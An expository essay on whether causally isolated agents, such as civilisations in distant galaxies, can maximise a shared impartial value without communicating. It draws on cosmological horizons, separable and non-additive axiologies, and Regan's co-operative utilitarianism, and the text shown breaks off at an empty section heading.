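# Can distant agents who share an impartial value maximise it without communicating?

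## What is the question, and what does it take for granted?

Coordination without communication is a problem in decision theory, game theory and ethics. Several agents must each choose without hearing from the others, and how good the outcome is depends on all their choices together. In the extreme version, the agents live so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them, and they all want the same thing.

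Suppose two civilisations live in galaxies 40 billion light years apart. Each wants the universe as a whole to contain as much welfare as possible, and neither minds where that welfare is. Neither will ever learn what the other did, or even that the other existed. Each still has to decide what to do with its own galaxy, and the total welfare depends on both decisions. Can they make that total as high as possible?

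### How far is out of reach?

The expansion of space makes some messages impossible, whereas the finite speed of light only makes them slow. Galaxies that gravity does not hold together move apart as the space between them stretches. In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), this expansion keeps speeding up because of dark energy, whose nature is still unknown. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that light leaving Earth today will pass fewer and fewer galaxies as the gaps widen, and will never reach a galaxy that now lies more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that radius the affectable universe.

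Telescopes reach much further than that. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, because the oldest light set out when everything was far closer together. All these distances are "comoving", which means they factor out the expansion of the universe, so a galaxy's distance stays roughly constant over time. Fewer than one in twenty of the galaxies now observable from Earth are close enough for anyone here ever to affect, and about three more move out of reach every year.

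We can use Ord's limits to work out the causal relationship between two civilisations alive today. The last boundary in the table is twice the radius of the observable universe.

| Distance apart today (billion light years) | What can still pass between them |
|---|---|
| Up to 8.2 | A message and a reply |
| 8.2 to 16.5 | A message, but no reply to it |
| 16.5 to 33.0 | Nothing directly, though travellers from each could meet somewhere in between |
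| 33.0 to 92.8 | Nothing, and no place exists that both can still affect |
| Over 92.8 | Nothing, and no past event has ever influenced both |

Agents are causally isolated when none of them can now affect or signal another. Civilisations today are isolated in this sense if they are more than 16.5 billion light years apart. Isolated agents may still know something about each other's regions. Each civilisation in the example could in principle observe the other's region, but only as it was less than 100 million years after the Big Bang, before any civilisation existed there.

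The universe has plenty of room for such distant agents. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a 2011 estimate, made with 99% confidence, that the whole universe is at least about 7.7 times the size of the observable part. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* allows that infinitely many galaxies may lie beyond the horizon, unless the universe is so small that we can already see all of it with telescopes. If the universe is infinite, the total amount of welfare might be infinite whatever anyone did, and "as much as possible" would lose its plain meaning. The question assumes that agents can still rank outcomes as better or worse. It also assumes that distant agents exist, though nobody knows whether they do.

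The distances depend on dark energy staying constant, and astronomers disagree about whether it does. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports on the first three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. The data suggest that the expansion of the universe is still accelerating but that the acceleration is dwindling. The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling he is even more confident than that in thinking their interpretation is wrong. A technical review, *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), finds a mild-to-moderate preference for changing dark energy, much too weak to rule out ΛCDM, the standard model in which dark energy is constant. It traces that preference almost entirely to one set of relatively nearby supernovae.

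Ord describes the possibilities with a number *w*, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. ΛCDM sets *w* at −1. For any value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only finitely many galaxies are ever reachable, so only the figures change. Above −1/3 the limit disappears, and light can eventually reach any galaxy. Even then, a reply from 40 billion light years away would take tens of billions of years. A civilisation with a decision to make this millennium would therefore have to make it without contact, whether or not contact is ever possible.

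### Old companions, strangers and slow correspondents

Some isolated agents were once in contact. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years the Local Group (the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies that gravity binds to it) will be cut off from everything else, and that other groups will be cut off at around the same time. If one civilisation had settled many groups by then, its branches would continue in isolation but share a history.

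A branch can lose touch much sooner than that. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the reach of light as a budget, 16.6 billion light years by his reckoning. A ship travelling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance *R* uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, because that is how far light would have gone in the meantime. Each message between the new colony and home then uses up another *R*. Setting the sum equal to the budget gives the greatest distance at which *n* messages can still pass, one after another:

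*Rₙ* = *v* × 16.6 / (1 + *vn*)

The share of the settled volume that lies within this distance is 1/(1 + *vn*)³. If a civilisation spreads at close to the speed of light, only an eighth of that volume is near enough for even one message home (*n* = 1), so colonies in the rest can never report that they arrived. At 26% of the speed of light, half the volume is too far away. Colonies that far out have only the plans, habits and promises they took with them and any messages that left home early enough to reach them.

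The shared past that matters for planning is a common ancestor, founder or teacher, and strangers have none. Civilisations that arose independently may still share a past in the physicist's sense. The two in the example, 40 billion light years apart, both descend from a hot early universe in which a single event could influence both regions, but nobody was alive then to make an agreement.

Other distant agents can signal, but only slowly or faintly. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange roughly 2,770 successive messages with NGC 300, which he gives as the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, but each message would take six million years to arrive. With the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, it could exchange about 70. Signals may also arrive too faint to read. Ord notes that today's television broadcasts will reach the edge of the affectable universe,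 but may be too thinly spread and stretched in wavelength to detect there. Agents in this position are not causally isolated, but they must make any decision that can't wait for the next message as if they were.

### Whose value is it?

An outcome is a whole history of the universe, including both civilisations' galaxies. A value is impartial, or agent-neutral, if it ranks outcomes the same way for every agent. Wanting as much welfare as possible, wherever it occurs, is impartial. With this value, either civilisation would choose eleven billion happy lives in the other's galaxy over ten billion equally happy lives in its own.

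An agent-relative value, such as "my survival", refers to the agent who holds it. Two civilisations that each care only about their own survival describe their aim in the same words but want different things, because the survival of one does not achieve the other's aim.

Olson gives an example of how much this can change. He takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom the idea of a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, whose goals concern only its home planet. It might still spread through the cosmos to gather resources for computers and fortifications. But a colony that can send nothing back is no use to it, so it would presumably stop expanding at the greatest distance from which a signal can still return. A civilisation that cares about welfare impartially has no such reason to stop. It counts a good life beyond that distance as much as one nearby, and can want that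 life to go well even with no hope of hearing about it.

A value is subjective if it depends on the attitudes of the one who values. This concerns the value's source, whereas being impartial or agent-relative concerns its content, so a value can be both subjective and impartial. Suppose a woman wants there to be more music in the universe, whether or not she gets to hear it, and music is good only because she and others like her care about it. The value is subjective because it would vanish if they stopped caring. It is also impartial, because she favours a concert in a galaxy she will never see as much as one in her own street. A value can also be agent-relative without being subjective. Many people think, for example, that parents ought to give special care to their own children regardless of how the parents feel about it.

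The music lover also shows that impartial agents can disagree. Someone who wants less music anywhere is just as impartial as she is, yet they disagree about every concert, wherever it is. So the question also assumes that the agents all hold the same impartial value. If each is to count on the others, it assumes too that each has good reason to believe they share it. Colonies with a common founder might have such reason, but that is a large assumption to make about strangers.

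### What would it be to maximise?

If we grant this assumption for now, the agents are playing what game theorists call a common-payoff game, in which each outcome is worth the same to every player. For example, suppose two drivers are approaching each other on a narrow road in a country with no rule about which side to take. Both want only that nobody crashes. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise they collide, which is worth 0 to each.

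Contributors to the online forum LessWrong define coordination as distinct actors jointly choosing their actions to achieve a favourable outcome, and their example of an easy case is drivers choosing which side of the road to use. They keep the word "cooperation" for cases where somebody stands to gain in the short run by acting against the group. The drivers face no such temptation, and neither do agents whose only value is the shared one. If these agents fail to maximise that value, the cause must be what they know, what they expect of each other, or how they reason, rather than selfishness.

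A joint plan assigns to each agent what it is to do in each situation it may find itself in. "Both keep left" is a joint plan. Write *V* for the shared value, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the two agents' parts in a plan. The plan is an equilibrium if no agent can improve matters, by its own aims, by changing its part alone. In a common-payoff game this means that for every alternative part *s*₁′ or *s*₂′,

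*V*(*s*₁′, *s*₂) ≤ *V*(*s*₁, *s*₂) and *V*(*s*₁, *s*₂′) ≤ *V*(*s*₁, *s*₂).

"Both keep left" and "both keep right" each pass the test, because a driver who swerves alone causes a crash. The test covers only one agent's change at a time, so it doesn't show whether the agents could do better by changing together.

To maximise is to reach the best joint outcome available, given what each agent knows. In thick fog, each of the two drivers can follow a plan to pull over if their own headlights fail, but not a plan to pull over if the other's fail, because neither would find out. Distant civilisations can observe almost nothing about each other, so a plan for them may include "if your galaxy has few habitable planets, do this", but not "if the other galaxy has few". A fair standard therefore compares only plans that the agents could carry out on their own information. The best of these is the one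 with the highest value on average over what the agents cannot know, though it can still turn out badly.

### Two quick answers

One quick answer is that the question is empty, because agents with the same aim have nothing to coordinate. If each does the most good it can where it is, the total will be as large as possible. On this view, distant agents might need an arrangement if their aims differed. *Acausal Trade*, a reference entry, describes one proposed arrangement, in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, without communicating or affecting each other. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a related proposal. Agents who already want the same thing seem to have nothing to trade.

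The other quick answer is that the task is hopeless. Coordinating means fitting one's action to somebody else's, and an agent who can neither observe nor influence the other has nothing to fit its action to, so any match would be luck. One reply is that an agent's own choice can be evidence of what a similar agent chooses. Whether that evidence should affect the choice is disputed between causal decision theory, which counts only what an act would cause, and evidential decision theory, which also counts what the act would indicate.

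Both answers are claims about every case, so one clear exception would refute either. The claim that there is nothing to coordinate would be false if every agent in some common-payoff game did something sensible by the shared value and the result was still worse than it could have been. Two isolated agents would refute the claim of hopelessness if they matched their actions more often than chance would allow, for a reason each could have worked out alone.

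## If they all want the same thing, when is there anything to coordinate?

Agents who share an aim have nothing to coordinate if the value of the whole is just the sum of what each achieves in its own region. Suppose there are *n* civilisations. Write *aᵢ* for what civilisation *i* does and *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*) for the value of what then happens in its region. The shared value is separable if

*V* = *v*₁(*a*₁) + *v*₂(*a*₂) + … + *vₙ*(*aₙ*).

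Let *aᵢ*\* be the choice that makes *vᵢ* as large as possible. Whatever the civilisations actually do, *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*) ≤ *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*\*) for every *i*. Adding up these *n* inequalities gives

*V*(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) ≤ *V*(*a*₁\*, …, *aₙ*\*).

So no joint plan beats the one in which each civilisation does the best it can at home. A civilisation needs to know only its own term, not how many others there are, what they can do, or whether they will choose badly. The proof also works under uncertainty, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if one unknown fact affects every region.

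### Which values are sums?

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. This is a sum of separate regional totals as long as nothing that happens in one region affects another. Causal isolation doesn't quite guarantee that, because settlers from two isolated civilisations could still meet in between if the civilisations are within 33 billion light years of each other, and the welfare there would depend on both.

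Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, sort theories of a population's value by whether each life contributes to it separately. If each life does, the population's value is also the sum of its regions' values.

| Theory | Value of a population | A sum over regions? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Sum of each life's welfare *w* | Yes |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Sum of *w* − *c*, where *c* is the welfare a new life must exceed to improve the world | Yes |
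| Prioritarianism | Sum of *f*(*w*), where *f* rises with welfare but less steeply for the better off | Yes |
| Average utilitarianism | Total welfare divided by the number of lives | No |
| Variable-value views | Average welfare times a function of population size that levels off | No |
| Two-factor egalitarianism | Total or average welfare, minus a penalty for inequality | No |

Prioritarianism and egalitarianism are easy to confuse because they can favour the same choice. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap, and can move either to a suburb where the first would flourish or to a city where the second could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other would from the city. A prioritarian may still choose the city because gains matter more when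 they go to people who are badly off, and an egalitarian may choose it because it narrows the gap between the children. Among isolated civilisations, a prioritarian one can weigh the lives in its own region without considering any others, while an egalitarian one has to compare them with lives it will never observe.

If regions cannot physically influence each other, they can interact only through how the shared value counts their actions. What one civilisation does can change how much the other's actions are worth.

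### Variety and duplicates

Suppose the universe is better for containing both music and mathematics, and the more there is of either, the less a further unit adds. Let *A* and *B* be the resources that go to music and to mathematics anywhere in the universe, and let

*V* = √*A* + √*B*.

Two civilisations each have one unit of resources. If a unit is indivisible, each must choose one pursuit. If both choose music, *V* = √2, or about 1.41. If one chooses music and the other mathematics, *V* = 2.

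Now make music slightly more valuable, so that *V* = 1.1√*A* + √*B*. A civilisation that considers only its own region will choose music, because music adds 1.1 there and mathematics adds only 1. If both do this, *V* is about 1.56, roughly a quarter less than the 2.1 they would have got by splitting the tasks. One of them should have chosen mathematics, but two civilisations in the same position can't tell which. If each tosses a coin, they have an even chance of splitting the tasks. So agents with the same aim can still have something to coordinate.

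This difficulty disappears if units are divisible. With the original formula, each civilisation can spend half its unit on music and half on mathematics. Then *A* = *B* = 1 and *V* = 2, the most that two units can achieve, even though both civilisations behave identically. The same rule is best for any number of civilisations, provided they all follow it, so none needs to know how many others there are.

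*The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from the research organisation Forethought, develops a full theory along these lines. It starts by comparing two worlds of the same size. In the first, people live very good and very different lives. In the second, everyone lives a copy of the best of those lives. The second has more welfare, but Forethought judges the first to be better. The theory places different types of experience at different points on a map. Each good experience adds welfare at its own point and at those nearby, and the value at each point rises with the welfare there but levels off. In a toy version with nine types, welfare *x* at a point is worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1. A world with only one type of experience has a value below 6, however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach 9.

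In the extreme case, duplicates add no value. Two civilisations that independently write the same symphony then add only one symphony's worth of value, and would have done better to write different ones. Each could split its effort between two symphonies, but that doesn't help if half a symphony is worthless. A civilisation with a galaxy's resources could write both.

On Forethought's theory, an agent that values variety would seldom need to think about distant regions. Dissimilar experiences affect different parts of the map, and their values add up. Forethought also suggests that even similar experiences should add up almost linearly until there are enormous numbers of them. One formula that would do this is still linear to within about one part in 10,000 when a type is halfway to its maximum value. But distant galaxies might contain enormous numbers of similar lives, and if they do, those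 lives change what is worth creating here.

### At least one survivor

There can also be nothing to coordinate when the value depends on a threshold and is not a sum. Suppose all that matters is that at least one civilisation survives. If the civilisations' risks are independent, each should still make its own survival as likely as possible, because that always raises the chance that at least one survives.

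It is different if the civilisations face the same unknown. Suppose two of them must each adopt one of two technologies. There is a 60% chance that the first is safe everywhere and the second is fatal, and a 40% chance of the reverse. A civilisation thinking only of its own survival will choose the first.

| Choices | Expected number of survivors | Chance of at least one survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the likelier technology | 1.2 | 60% |
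| One chooses each | 1.0 | 100% |

If value is the number of civilisations that survive, it is separable, and both should choose the technology with the better odds of survival. If all that matters is that at least one survives, they should choose different technologies, and again neither knows which of them should take the worse odds.

### Equality across a gap

Parfit also imagined a Divided World, whose two halves have no contact with or knowledge of each other. *Utility, Equality and Priority* (2005), a blog post on Parfit's article, compares two versions of it. In the first, half the people have a welfare of 100 and half have 200. In the second, everyone has 145. The first has more welfare. Since neither half can envy the other, anyone who prefers the second on grounds of equality must think inequality is bad in itself.

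One of the measures that Tarsney and Thomas discuss is total welfare minus a penalty based on the average gap between any two people. For two halves of equal size, at welfare levels *x* and *y*, it comes to

*V* = *x* + *y* − *α*|*x* − *y*|

for each pair made up of one person from either half. The weight *α* lies between 0 and ½, which ensures that raising anyone's welfare is always an improvement. With this measure, everyone at 145 is better whenever *α* is more than 0.1.

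If each half could simply raise its own welfare, it should do so, whatever the other half did. But suppose each has to choose between a cautious policy that gives all its people 145 and a risky one that gives them all either 100 or 200, with equal probability and independently of the other half's result. With *α* at 0.3, the expected value is 290 if both are cautious, 285 if both take the risk, and 280 if only one does. So each should choose whichever policy the other will choose. They could end up with 285 and stay there, since neither could raise the expected value by changing alone.

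Not everyone who cares about equality will accept that such cases arise. Arneson (2014) writes that the badness of inequality between people far apart in time or space "lacks the ring of plausibility". Some egalitarians object only to inequality between people who stand in a morally significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. Civilisations that have never met have no such relationship, so these egalitarians care only about inequality within each region, and the value is again a sum over regions.

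### Averages, and the difference between a fact and a plan

Average utilitarians also have to think about distant regions, but mainly because they lack information. Suppose a civilisation of 10 billion people with welfare 10 is deciding whether to add 10 billion more with welfare 5. Another 10 billion people live far away and have no decisions left to make. If their welfare is −2, the overall average is 4, and the newcomers would raise it to 4.33. If their welfare is 8, the average is 9, and the newcomers would lower it to 7.67. The civilisation needs to know how well the distant people live, but it has no joint choice to make with them.

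Even when many average utilitarians are choosing at once, they would have nothing to coordinate if they all knew *λ*, the highest overall average welfare that any joint plan could achieve. Suppose each civilisation *i* makes *nᵢ*(*wᵢ* − *λ*) as large as possible, where *nᵢ* is the number of people it ends up with and *wᵢ* is their average welfare. Under the best plan, these terms add up to zero. Each civilisation has made its own term at least as large as it would be under that plan, so the terms now add up to zero or more, which means that the overall average is at least *λ*. The civilisations could therefore achieve the best average without communicating. But to calculate *λ*, a civilisation has to know what every region could do, and isolated civilisations don't.

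An agent can avoid needing this knowledge by averaging only over the people in its own causal future, the part of the universe it can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show how this can bring two average utilitarians, A and B, into conflict. A must create either one person with welfare 0, whose life will be over before B's choice takes effect, or one person with welfare −1, who will live later. B then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

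If A creates the earlier person, B doesn't count that person and creates a single person with welfare 6. The average in A's future is then 3. If A creates the later person, B has to count that person and prefers to create three people with welfare 5. That gives A an average of 3.5, so A deliberately creates the worse life. Both agents would have preferred the earlier person followed by the three, which gives an average of 3.75 in A's future and 5 in B's. They accept the same theory and know all the facts, but they don't want the same thing, because "the average in my future" is an agent-relative value.

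### Egyptians and unreachable aliens

It may seem absurd that people we can't affect should change what we ought to do. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, credit Jefferson McMahan with this objection to average utilitarianism, and Parfit with its standard example. If a new life is good only when it raises average wellbeing, a couple deciding whether to have a child should first find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Critics call this the Egyptology objection, and some form of it applies to any view that isn't separable.

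The philosopher Kalle Grill tried to avoid it by averaging only among people born at about the same time and then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that an ancient Mesoamerican had no more reason than we do to consult the welfare of Egyptians, even those who were her contemporaries. They think the same of aliens in galaxies too distant to contact. Special relativity creates another problem for Grill's view. Observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant births happen at the same time, so they could group people differently and rank the same outcomes differently, in which case the value might not be impartial.

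If the objection shows that facts about unaffected people never matter, then value must be separable. Given some standard assumptions (for instance, that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare), the only views left are in the family that contains total utilitarianism, critical-level views and prioritarianism. Isolated agents with any of these values have nothing to coordinate. But Tarsney and colleagues do not think the objection establishes this much, because some unaffected people do seem relevant, such as the community a child will be born into.

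Forethought's reply relies on similarity instead. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to consider that before making another, and to prefer creating something new. This reply succeeds in making most Egyptians and most aliens irrelevant, leaving only those whose lives closely resemble the lives we might create. But it won't persuade anyone who thinks that a happy life is worth just as much however many others have lived one like it.

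### A small agent in a large universe

Even if value isn't separable, it may behave almost as if it were. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for a wide range of theories, provided the background population is large enough. The background population consists of the lives that will exist at the same levels of welfare whatever the agent chooses.

The proof is easiest to follow for average utilitarianism. Suppose the background *Z* contains |*Z*| people with average welfare *c*, and an agent can add a population *X* of |*X*| people. The overall average then changes by

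(total welfare of *X* − *c*|*X*|) / (|*X*| + |*Z*|).

The top line is the value of *X* in critical-level utilitarianism with critical level *c*. If *Z* is large enough, the bottom line is nearly the same for every option, so the agent will rank its options almost exactly as a critical-level utilitarian would.

In one of their examples, ten billion people have welfare 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create *n* new people with welfare 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian prefers the first option however large *n* is. Now let *n* be 100 billion and add a background whose average welfare is 0. Once the background exceeds about 4.3 billion people, the average utilitarian prefers to create the new people, as a total utilitarian would.

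Variable-value views also converge on critical-level utilitarianism. The main egalitarian theories converge on prioritarianism if the background population grows while its whole distribution of welfare stays fixed. How large the background must be depends on the options, and the theorems cover only finite populations. One exception is a theory that weights lives by their rank, counting up from the worst off, with weights that shrink geometrically towards zero. With a large background, this theory leads to absolute priority for the worse off, which is extreme but still separable in that the background doesn't affect comparisons.

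The real background may be large enough. Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, against fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. They also calculate that the universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be beyond our influence. They are much less confident in this second estimate because it depends on aliens existing.

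They illustrate the effect by calculating how much present welfare an average utilitarian should sacrifice for a small reduction in the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They assume 10¹⁰ people now with welfare 1, a possible future population of 10¹⁷ with welfare 2, a background population with average welfare 0, and a 50% risk of catastrophe. The exchange rate between present welfare and risk reduction is about 2 with no background population, about 4,000 with a background population of 10¹³, and about 20 million with one of 10²⁰, which is almost exactly the rate a critical-level utilitarian would accept.

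For a single small agent, then, most of the non-additive theories reduce to additive ones. The agent needs to know roughly what the background is like, but it doesn't have to match its choice to anyone else's. But the theorems assume that the background is fixed, and other civilisations may still be making their own choices.

Suppose value is *V* = √*A* + √*B*, and the universe already contains a million units of music (*A*) and 990,000 of mathematics (*B*). One more unit of mathematics is worth slightly more than one more of music, so a civilisation with a single unit to spend should choose mathematics if everything else is settled. If a million civilisations all reason this way, the universe ends up with 1,990,000 units of mathematics and still only a million of music, and *V* is about 2,411. If they had put 49.5% of their resources into music and the rest into mathematics, *V* would have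 been about 2,445. They lose value because each treats the others' choices as settled when all of them are still choosing.

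## If each agent does its best, does the group do its best?

The group does not always do its best, even if each agent does its best and is right about what the others are doing. The two halves of Parfit's Divided World could get stuck with the risky policy. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) examines a simpler case of the same kind. Whiff and Poof are the only two agents in the moral universe. Each can push a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The value of the resulting world is as follows.

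| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Game theorists call this a High-Low game. The players all receive the same payoff, and they can match in two ways, one better than the other. If they fail to match, they gain nothing.

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent in the circumstances. Whiff's circumstances include whatever Poof does. Suppose neither pushes. Whiff has acted rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Each has done the best it could, but together they have produced 4 units less than if both had pushed.

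Regan is concerned with which acts are in fact right, whatever the agents believe. But an agent who doesn't know what the other will do needs to estimate how likely the other is to push. If Poof pushes with probability *p*, the expected value is 10*p* if Whiff pushes and 6(1 − *p*) if Whiff doesn't. Pushing is better when *p* is greater than 0.375.

Whiff therefore doesn't need to be confident that Poof will push, but it does need some basis for estimating the chance. Poof's choice depends on what Poof expects of Whiff, which depends on what Poof thinks Whiff expects of Poof. If each puts the other's chance of pushing at 30%, neither will push, and neither will see any evidence afterwards that its estimate was wrong.

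### Isn't it obvious?

Regan agrees that both should obviously push, but denies that act utilitarianism explains why. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had argued that rational agents of goodwill who knew enough about each other would choose as if they had planned together. Regan replies that this argument never uses the act-utilitarian principle. The principle only requires Whiff to match Poof, so if Poof somehow fails to see that both should push, and doesn't push, it requires Whiff not to push either.

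Another argument appeals to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so they must have the same duty, and the best thing for both to do is push. Regan tests this by changing the values to 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. By the symmetry argument, both should still push, but then either could have raised the value from 3 to 4 by holding back. J. J. C. Smart suggested that agents in such a case should randomise, all with the same odds. The best odds here are an 80% chance of pushing, which gives an average value of 3.2, less than the 4 they would get if only one pushed.

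Whiff might instead treat Poof's choice as a coin toss. This works in the original case, where pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has 3, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose the only change is that the value is 5, not 0, when Whiff alone pushes. If each treats the other's choice as a coin toss, Whiff should push (7.5 against 3) and Poof should not (5 against 5.5). The result is worth 5, which is less than if both had pushed or neither had.

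Finally, Whiff might reason that Poof is a perfect act utilitarian, who will do the right thing whatever Whiff does. If Whiff pushes, Poof will push, and if Whiff doesn't, Poof won't, so Whiff should push. Regan objects that this makes Poof's choice depend on Whiff's. Since Poof can reason in the same way, each choice would have to determine the other. Whiff can assume only that Poof does in fact act rightly, and Poof does so by not pushing if Whiff doesn't push. (An evidential decision theorist could treat Whiff's choice as a sign of Poof's without claiming that it determines it.)

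### Would an agreement help?

Even if Whiff and Poof could talk, a promise might not help them. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), the legal philosopher D. H. Hodgson had already claimed that perfectly rational act utilitarians who knew each other to be such could make no use of promises, or even of statements. An act utilitarian keeps a promise only if keeping it does the most good. That often depends on whether the other person expects her to keep it, and he has reason to expect this only if she has reason to keep it. Her reason and his each depend on the other, so nothing establishes the expectation in the first place.

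David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). He imagined two utilitarians in separate rooms who need to press buttons of the same colour. One sends the other a message that she has pressed red. If he expects her to be truthful, he has an excellent reason to press red, and she has an excellent reason to be truthful. Knowing that they are both rational utilitarians isn't enough to create that expectation, but it doesn't conflict with it, and they may know other things about each other that do create it. Allan Gibbard defended act-utilitarian agreements along similar lines.

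Peter Singer and Mackie seemed to make the stronger claim that such agents could always get an agreement started. Singer argued that a hearer has no more reason to expect a lie than the truth, and that it is slightly easier to take a remark at face value. Once the speaker knows this, the tendency can grow into a firm expectation. Regan answers that ignoring the remark is easier still. Mackie imagined calling "Go to your left!" to someone about to bump into him. Regan says that if nobody yet used speech to communicate, the other person would have better reason to think Mackie was exercising his voice than trying to communicate.

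Regan accepts that these replies refute Hodgson. Act utilitarians can use agreements, but nothing in their theory ensures that they will. If Whiff and Poof agree to push and neither does, each has still done the best thing given what the other did. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, adds in its comments that saying "let's push" is redundant, since both can already see that pushing together is better. Isolation therefore isn't the source of the problem, although it removes many of the ordinary ways people come to expect things of each other.

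### What Regan proves

Regan first shows that whenever a group produces the best outcome it can, every member acts rightly by act utilitarian standards. If one member, Smith, were not acting rightly, Smith could improve the outcome by acting differently, so the group would not be producing the best outcome it could. In a common-payoff game, this means that the best joint plan is always an equilibrium. But the example of Whiff and Poof shows that an equilibrium need not be the best plan.

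In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they are certain to achieve its aims less well than if nobody had done so. Only a theory that gives different agents different aims can have this defect, because when everyone has the same aims, the best outcome is always among those that successful followers could reach. According to Woodard's *Group-Based Reasons for Action* (2003), Regan and Parfit agree that individual reasoning does not lead agents away from the best outcome but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

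The word "certain" matters in Parfit's definition. Suppose Whiff and Poof each have three buttons, A, B and C. The value is 6 if both press A, 8 if both press B, 10 if one presses B and the other C, and 0 otherwise. If both press A, both act rightly. If both press B, both act wrongly, because either could have raised the value to 10 by pressing C. So two agents who follow act utilitarianism perfectly can do worse than two who both fail to follow it. Parfit's claim is still true, because two agents who follow the theory perfectly could also reach 10, but it does not rule out their ending up with 6.

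A rule that every agent must do its part in the best plan for everyone would guarantee the best outcome if all obeyed. But it would require Whiff to push even if Poof was not going to, which would produce 0 when Whiff could have had 6 by not pushing. Regan wants a theory that avoids both faults. He calls a theory adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, are sure to produce the best outcome they can together, given what everyone else does.

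He then proves that no theory concerned only with acts can be adaptable. Given Poof's behaviour, such a theory permits one or both of Whiff's acts. Whiff satisfies the theory by doing a permitted act, however he came to choose it.

Suppose such a theory is adaptable. When Poof doesn't push, the theory can't permit Whiff to push, because Whiff could then satisfy it and bring about 0. That is less than Whiff could have achieved alone and less than the two could have achieved together, so the theory would not be adaptable whether or not Poof also satisfied it. It must therefore require Whiff not to push when Poof doesn't and, by the same reasoning, require Poof not to push when Whiff doesn't. If neither pushes, then, both satisfy the theory but together produce 6 when they could have produced 10, so the theory is not adaptable.

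The proof covers every theory that requires only acts, including act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism, so an adaptable theory has to require something besides acts.

### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's own five-step theory also requires attitudes and beliefs. It tells each agent to co-operate "with whoever else is co-operating" to produce the best consequences possible, given the behaviour of those who are not.

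1. Be ready to do your part in a joint effort to produce the best outcome, whoever else turns out to be in it.
2. Identify the other agents who are also ready, who understand the situation, and who correctly identify their fellow co-operators.
3. Find out how the remaining agents are behaving, or how they would respond to what the co-operators do.
4. Work out the best plan for the co-operators in the light of that behaviour.
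5. Do your part in the plan.

If Poof selfishly refuses to push, Whiff finds nobody to co-operate with at the second step. Whiff's best plan alone is then not to push either, which secures 6. Regan calls this co-operating with the empty class, and it amounts to ordinary act utilitarianism. If both satisfy the theory, they recognise each other as co-operators and push.

Someone can do the right act without being a co-operator. Suppose Poof is selfish and pushes only because he has misjudged his own interests. Whiff should push too, and the value will be 10, but they will not have co-operated. Co-operators must also have correct beliefs about each other's motives and understanding. These layers of belief could in principle go on forever (Whiff believes that Poof believes that Whiff understands, and so on), but Regan requires correct beliefs only at the first few levels and no false beliefs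 at higher ones.

The theory depends mainly on the second step. If Whiff and Poof could both satisfy the theory while each mistook the other for a non-co-operator, neither would push, and the theory would fail just as act utilitarianism does. Regan therefore requires them to identify each other correctly, and he gives a detailed procedure to show that they can do so in finitely many steps without circular reasoning. A co-operator doesn't have to know in advance which act another will choose, only that the other will act on its own conclusion about the best plan.

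A commenter on the blog post objects that identifying co-operators takes time. If the buttons work only for a moment, co-operative utilitarians will still be investigating when the buttons stop working. The reply is that the theory requires true beliefs about who will co-operate, and an agent might form these immediately. A version of the objection still holds if forming the beliefs takes too long. Distant civilisations face a different problem, since they may have plenty of time but no way to investigate.

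Regan thinks agents can co-operate without conferring, provided each is well informed and confident of the other's goodwill and understanding. Colonies with the same founder might have grounds for that confidence. Strangers could satisfy the theory if their beliefs about each other happened to be true, but they might have no way to check those beliefs.

Suppose each of two civilisations is a co-operator with probability *c*, independently of the other, and that non-co-operators never push. If co-operators push, the average value is

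10*c*² + 6(1 − *c*)².

If co-operators don't push, the average is 6, so pushing is better for them only if *c* is greater than 0.75. Yet a co-operator who expects any other co-operator to push should push whenever *c* is greater than 0.375. At *c* = 0.5, co-operators who push get 4 on average when they could have had 6, and neither can improve the result by being the only one to hold back. If co-operators can't identify each other, it may be better for them not to push.

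### Parfit's simpler remedy

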